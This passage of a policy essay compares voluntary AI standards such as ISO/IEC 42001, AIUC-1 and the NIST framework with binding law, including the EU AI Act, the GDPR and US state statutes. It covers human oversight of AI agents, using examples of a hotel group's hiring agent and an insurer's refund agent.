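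The GDPR already offers her much more. She can ask for the data the group holds about her and, if the decision was automated, for an explanation of how it was reached. Where the group relies on the contract or consent exception, she can have a person review the decision and can tell that person what she did in those two years. If no exception applies, the automated decision was unlawful. She can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation for financial and non-financial damage. The main obstacle may be time, because the group normally has a month to answer a request and the job may be gone by then.

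The AI Act adds notice and a further right to explanation. The right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, as can anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. But the Act doesn't give her a right to have the decision reviewed or to receive compensation.

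Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc argues that this makes it secondary to the GDPR. The criticism is fair for a decision like "send all", but Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't solely automated. If the recruiter had read the file properly and still relied on the score, the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions might not apply, and Article 86 would then matter most.

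The San Diego applicant should receive a notice before the group uses the agent on her application. After a rejection, she can ask what the technology was for, how its logic worked and how the group used the output in her case. She may not be able to opt out, because a business can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. A business can also refuse one for hiring technology that it uses only to assess someone's ability to do the job, if the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The group would no doubt claim this hiring exception. She can complain to the agency or the state's attorney general but generally can't sue under the privacy law, so if she suspects discrimination, she would do better to rely on employment law.

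If the recruiter had met all three conditions for human involvement, the San Diego applicant would have none of these rights over automated decisions. The company would have treated her application more carefully, but if the recruiter had also counted career gaps against applicants, as the agent did, these rules would not entitle her to an explanation.

### Five shortfalls of voluntary standards

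Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while the European standard on quality management for AI providers manages risk to people outside it, as the AI Act requires. They think extra controls can't fix this difference in accountability. If the hotel group's agent is biased, the group risks bad publicity and weaker hires, while the applicant risks missing out on a job she was qualified for.

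The impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 also covers people outside the organisation, so the contrast with binding law is somewhat overstated. The important difference is that under the standard the organisation itself decides how much harm to applicants is acceptable, whereas under the AI Act an authority or court can decide that it accepted too much.

Under the voluntary standard, the group can exclude a control if it gives a reason, and it could have left recruitment out of the certificate's scope. It can't opt out of Article 26, because the Act classifies the agent by what it does. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" gives the law some flexibility too, but the group doesn't have the final say on what it means.

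**Rights of affected people.** ISO/IEC 42001 gives the applicant no right to be informed, to get an explanation or to be heard. The group may offer all three, but it can withdraw them next year. This seems the most serious shortfall, because the applicant is usually the only person who knows why there is a gap in her CV. Without a right to be heard, she may never be able to tell anyone who could correct the mistake.

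**Enforcement.** Under a voluntary standard, the group chooses and pays its own certification body. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which member states and the European Commission share enforcement. For systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, the Omnibus gives it powers that no certification body has, including entering business premises, examining records and sealing rooms during an inspection. But the Omnibus also cites delays in setting up national authorities, and a yearly audit may find more problems than a public authority that doesn't carry out inspections.

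**Penalties for a breach.** If a firm breaches a voluntary standard, the certification body can suspend or withdraw its certificate, which hurts if customers insist on one, but job applicants rarely do. The AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, sets fines for breaching Article 26 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the hotel group's turnover is €400 million, 3% is only €12 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms and to the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", so a family hotel with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €60,000.

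The list of breaches that carry this maximum does not include breaches of Articles 27 and 86. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, but the penalty for refusing an applicant an explanation could differ between countries. Under the GDPR, breaches of people's rights can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $2,663 for each violation, or $7,988 if it is intentional. If the agency counted 300 rejected applicants as 300 violations, the maximum would be about $799,000, or $2.4 million if the violations were intentional.

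These are maximums, and first offences rarely attract them. Even so, a manager deciding whether to pay for 15 hours of review has to weigh that expense against a possible fine.

### Where voluntary standards are ahead

The AI Act's oversight duties do not cover most of the agents discussed so far. Nannini and colleagues list a customer-service agent that processes refunds as subject mainly to transparency and data protection rules, unless it is part of a decision about, for example, credit or insurance. The insurance broker may therefore have no duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer to its refund agent. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 already apply to any agent a firm chooses to include in their scope, whereas Article 26 does not bind the hotel group until December 2027.

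ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment from every organisation that claims conformity, including private employers that Article 27 doesn't cover. But the assessment under Article 27 is stricter for the organisations it does cover, because the authority sees the result.

The law on training has become weaker. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required firms to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, they need only take measures to support its development and explicitly don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty didn't suit every firm and burdened smaller ones in particular. ISO/IEC 42001 still requires competent staff and evidence of their competence. ISO 18587 sets criteria for post-editors' qualifications, while Article 26 of the AI Act leaves "necessary competence" undefined.

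AIUC-1, with its transaction caps and checks on tool calls, is much more specific about what an agent may do. Nannini and colleagues think the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement implies similar limits, enforced by software and not just by an instruction to the model. At the hotel group, the agent would then have no access to the email system until the recruiter had approved the list. This is sensible, but a company has to infer it from a general duty to resist attacks, while AIUC-1 states its limits explicitly.

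The law is also slow to address agents. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the Commission's help desk called its own thinking on them "only preliminary". Guidance on oversight in general is starting to appear. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, explains Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*, and the Omnibus adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

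Voluntary standards can still be out of date. Nannini and colleagues criticise the draft ISO/IEC 42105 for assuming a single system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. If the hotel group's agent delegates the CVs to one agent, the reference checks to another and the emails to a third, the recruiter may see only the final list. Neither the draft nor Article 14 specifies which intermediate steps she should be able to stop.

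## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

No law requires the hotel group to follow ISO/IEC 42001. But a statute can reward companies that follow a standard, and a customer or insurer can write one into a contract. A court can also use a standard to judge whether a company was careful or told the truth about its practices.

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

The company that sold the hotel group its hiring agent is a provider under the AI Act. From December 2027 it must be able to show that people can effectively oversee the agent, but it can choose how. The easiest way will be to follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. If the provider follows one, the law presumes that the agent meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. An authority can still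 challenge the agent, but it must show what is wrong with it.

The European Commission described the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, and a committee drafts the standard. Commission officials observe the work but cannot vote, and seven had registered with the AI committee at the time of the reply. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which starts the presumption. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

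EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, was the first AI Act standard to get this far. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

In its 2025 request for AI standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as applying to high-risk systems, and only to the requirements that the standard covers. It would help the company that built the hiring agent, but it wouldn't help the hotel group show that its recruiter is competent or has enough time, because those duties fall on the employer.

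### Why the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

CEN and CENELEC approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026, without changing the text. Their members had until September to give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The approval did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

The European foreword to the ISO/IEC text mentions no request from the Commission, and the table of contents has no Annex ZA, which relates a standard to EU legislation. The foreword to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) mentions both. Most importantly, the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal for the AI Act. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a certificate for "the European standard on AI management" without having any presumption of conformity.

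A document that mentions the AI Act in its title does not necessarily give a presumption of conformity either. The European committee is preparing an overview of the standards that support the Act, and the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that the document "will not lead to presumption of conformity".

| | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18229-3, human oversight | EN ISO/IEC 42001, AI management |
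|---|---|---|---|
| Commission request | Yes | Yes | None named |
| Comment period | Ended January 2026 | Ended 7 October 2026 in Germany | Ended 4 February 2026 in Slovenia |
| Approval | 12 July 2026 | Not yet | 13 March 2026 |
| Citation for the AI Act | October 2026 | No | No |
| Presumption | For the requirements it covers | No | No |

The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, still has to be published, reviewed by the Commission and cited. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish their delayed AI standards in the last quarter of 2026, which looks optimistic for a draft that was open for comment until October. EN 18286 took about nine months from the end of its comment period to its citation. At that pace, prEN 18229-3 would be cited around July 2027, five months before the oversight duties start for hiring systems. Until it is cited, a provider can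 use the draft as a guide but has to prove for itself that its system complies with Article 14.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

American states have no equivalent of the Official Journal. Some legislatures name a standard in the statute itself and offer a safe harbour, which protects an organisation from liability if it followed that standard.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a narrow version. The act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a violation that a company can't cure may cost it $80,000 to $200,000.

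A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through someone's feedback, through its own adversarial tests or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

Suppose a manager at the hotel group's Houston office instructs the hiring agent to mark down applicants over 50. The group's work on the NIST framework could protect it if an internal review uncovers the instruction, but not if the attorney general uncovers it first. Even then, the act allows 60 days after notice to cure a violation. The protection covers only claims under this act, so the applicants could still sue for age discrimination under employment law.

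It will be hard to judge whether an organisation "substantially complies" with NIST's framework, because the framework has no pass mark. A Texas court may have to decide how much of it is enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might be easier to present, since that standard presumably also counts as a recognised framework.

Colorado's 2024 AI act gave standards more legal weight than Texas law does, and it also required more of companies. It covered high-risk decisions such as hiring, and companies that used AI for them had to run a risk management programme. A company had a defence if it found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado's defence required a framework in every case, whereas a company in Texas doesn't need one if it finds the problem through its own adversarial tests.

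But Colorado has since amended the law, and an act of August 2025 moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A company that plans to rely on the 2024 defence should first check that the current text still contains it. Safe harbours generally have this weakness, because the legislature can change the protection after a company has spent a year adopting a framework to qualify for it.

### Contracts, procurement and insurance

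A contract can give a standard legal force without legislation. The insurance broker could require its supplier to keep the refund agent certified to AIUC-1 throughout the contract. It could also require controls that AIUC-1 leaves optional, such as the stop function in C009 or a person's approval of sensitive tool calls in D003.4. If the supplier then removes the stop function, it has broken the contract, and the broker can claim damages or end the agreement.

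The legal force a standard gains from a contract depends heavily on the wording. A promise that the agent "is certified" on the day of signing does not cover the following year. A promise to "follow" NIST's framework gives the broker little to enforce. Usually only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so a client who gets too small a refund can't rely on the broker's agreement with its supplier.

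Procurement applies the same pressure to many suppliers at once. If a health service buys only from certified companies, any company that wants its business must meet the standard. Buyers can also follow a standard themselves. In March 2025 the IEEE approved IEEE 3119, a standard for buying AI systems, according to *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025).

Insurance can turn such a preference into a condition. AIUC, for example, ties its cover for AI agents to AIUC-1. Suppose a bank buys only from vendors with $5 million of cover for their agents' mistakes, and the only insurer willing to provide it requires an AIUC-1 certificate. A vendor then can't win the bank's contract without the certificate, even if the bank has never heard of AIUC-1.

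An insurance policy also makes it expensive to misstate what the agent can do. If the vendor tells the insurer that each refund is capped at £200, but an engineer has removed the cap, the insurer may refuse to pay. This gives the vendor a reason to keep the control on between audits.

### False claims and reasonable care

A company may break the law if it claims to follow a voluntary standard that it ignores, even though ignoring the standard is legal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Mueller and Yoo note that the FTC has already brought cases against firms that misrepresented what their AI systems could do, and they suggest that government could also hold firms to their public claims about standards.

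In 2019 the FTC found that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had deceived consumers, in part by claiming to participate in the EU-US Privacy Shield, an earlier voluntary scheme, after its certification had lapsed. Joining was voluntary, but a company could not falsely claim to belong. The same reasoning would apply to a hotel group that kept an ISO/IEC 42001 logo on its recruitment page after losing the certificate.

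This kind of liability works best against precise claims. An investigator can check in a day whether a certificate is valid, but might argue for months about whether a firm is "aligned with NIST". The liability also doesn't apply to a firm that makes no claims, so a cautious lawyer may advise a firm to follow the standard without saying so publicly.

Standards also matter when someone sues for negligence, because the court has to decide what a reasonable company would have done. Mueller and Yoo describe adherence to a widely accepted technical standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence. The classic American example is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too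 slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

The broker could face a similar argument. Even if it showed that its refund agent met every core control in AIUC-1, a judge might still ask why nobody had connected the agent to the cancellation records, when doing so would have cost little and prevented the wrong payment.

Plaintiffs can use standards too, including recommendations that auditors can't enforce. ISO/IEC 42001 only recommends that reviewers have authority to override an AI system, so the hotel group can decline the recommendation and keep its certificate. But if someone sues the group over a decision that no reviewer could change, their lawyer can cite the recommendation in court as a description of what careful organisations do, and the group may lose money as a result.

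### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

All these routes put some public or commercial pressure behind a text that a private body wrote. Mueller and Yoo argue, roughly as follows, that governments should rely on such texts much more.

1. Somebody has to write detailed rules for AI, because auditors need something to check against and courts need something to judge by. The open question is who should do it.
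2. The fair comparison is between arrangements that can exist. The economist Harold Demsetz called it the "nirvana" fallacy to reject one because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Mueller and Yoo therefore mainly compare private standards with ordinary regulation.
3. Companies can choose between competing standards, so weak ones tend to lose. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi was faster, had a longer range and won. A rule imposed by government binds everyone even if it is a bad one.
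4. The private sector knows more about AI. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year there, which public agencies can't match.
5. Standards bodies can adapt faster. European officials had spent over a year on their draft AI Act when ChatGPT appeared and forced lawmakers to overhaul it.
6. Standards cross borders more easily than laws, so a firm can build one system for many countries.
7. The weaknesses are manageable. Firms may ignore a voluntary standard and industry may capture the drafting, but the threat of regulation, existing liability law and better-designed standards bodies can limit both problems.

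They conclude that private standards are the best of the imperfect options.

The argument from choice is much weaker for human oversight than for Wi-Fi. Someone with a slow connection notices and buys a different router. The hotel group chooses how closely to supervise its hiring agent, but a bad choice mostly harms applicants, who don't know which standard the group follows. Mueller and Yoo concede a similar problem with standards against algorithmic bias, which cost firms money without an immediate benefit. They expect the threat of regulation and a public backlash to provide the missing incentive.

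That threat looks unreliable in Europe, where the Digital Omnibus recently postponed the oversight duties for uses like hiring by sixteen months, partly because the standards weren't ready. A committee that drafts slowly can therefore weaken the threat that is supposed to keep private standard-setters acting in good faith.

Mueller and Yoo's argument is stronger when it relies on existing law. Employment discrimination law and negligence law apply to the hotel group whatever happens to the AI Act or any standard.

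### Who does the drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the European Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft the standards. The Commission, which decides whether an AI standard gets legal force, had already told the group that it held no documents indicating those affiliations. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

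Mueller and Yoo accept that capture is a real danger. Large companies employ people who work only on standards, while a charity may struggle to pay for one person's time. Consensus doesn't necessarily protect the smaller group, because standards bodies define it as the absence of sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, together with an effort to reconcile objections. If civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object, the committee can still declare a consensus.

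Their main reply is that regulation has the same problem. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They add that companies disagree with each other, since a chip maker and an app developer want different things.

The comparison with regulators is fair. The point about disagreement is less reassuring when it comes to oversight, because nearly every company that sells or uses AI agents saves money if the standard requires less human review. The chip maker and the app developer may well vote the same way on that question.

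Some public-interest groups do take part. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and the committee has a task group on inclusiveness. Mueller and Yoo suggest going further by requiring consensus within each group of participants, so that companies couldn't outnumber everyone else, and by paying stipends to groups that can't afford to attend. The consensus requirement seems more valuable, because groups that receive stipends could still be overruled.

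### Texts that people have to buy

ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs. DIN sells the draft of prEN 18229-3 from €105.20, and anyone who wanted to read the full text before commenting faced that price. Mueller and Yoo count paywalls among the "major shortcomings" of current AI standards, and their argument about standards crossing borders assumes that the standards are freely accessible.

The usual defence of charging for standards is that sales fund the standards bodies' work, and that the price is trivial for an organisation already paying for an audit, such as the hotel group. The price still matters to a rejected applicant who wants to know what proper oversight of the agent would have involved, and who may need several standards because they refer to each other.

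The defence weakens further once a standard has legal effect. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release to two non-profit organisations, including Public.Resource.Org. It is reasonable to charge for a private standard that nobody has to follow, but people should be able to read the law for free. NIST and the Model Context Protocol project already publish their texts for free, although somebody other than the readers then has to fund the drafting.

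### Whether consensus is too slow

The European AI standards were originally due in April 2025. A presentation by the Council of the European Union shows that the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, and the standard on human oversight has missed that date too. These delays count against the claim that standards bodies adapt faster than legislators.

Mueller and Yoo could answer that these committees were writing standards that a government had ordered, for a law with fixed requirements. AIUC-1, which no government commissioned, had a new release in July 2026. But AIUC can move quickly because one company controls the text, so its speed doesn't show that consensus can be fast. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that every extra participant makes a standard more legitimate, up to a point, but also slows its development.

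To save time, CEN-CENELEC allowed some drafts to skip the final vote. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC reply that the measure is temporary and that all national members and stakeholders can still comment on drafts. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because objections may still have to wait for the second edition.

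Setting a standard too quickly can also make it technically worse. In the 1980s, ISO planned a complete set of network standards before most of it had been tried in practice. Many governments backed the standards, but they were too complex and lost to the internet protocols of a rival body, which approved a standard only after seeing working versions of it. A committee on human oversight could likewise have a few companies try out a review procedure before adopting it.
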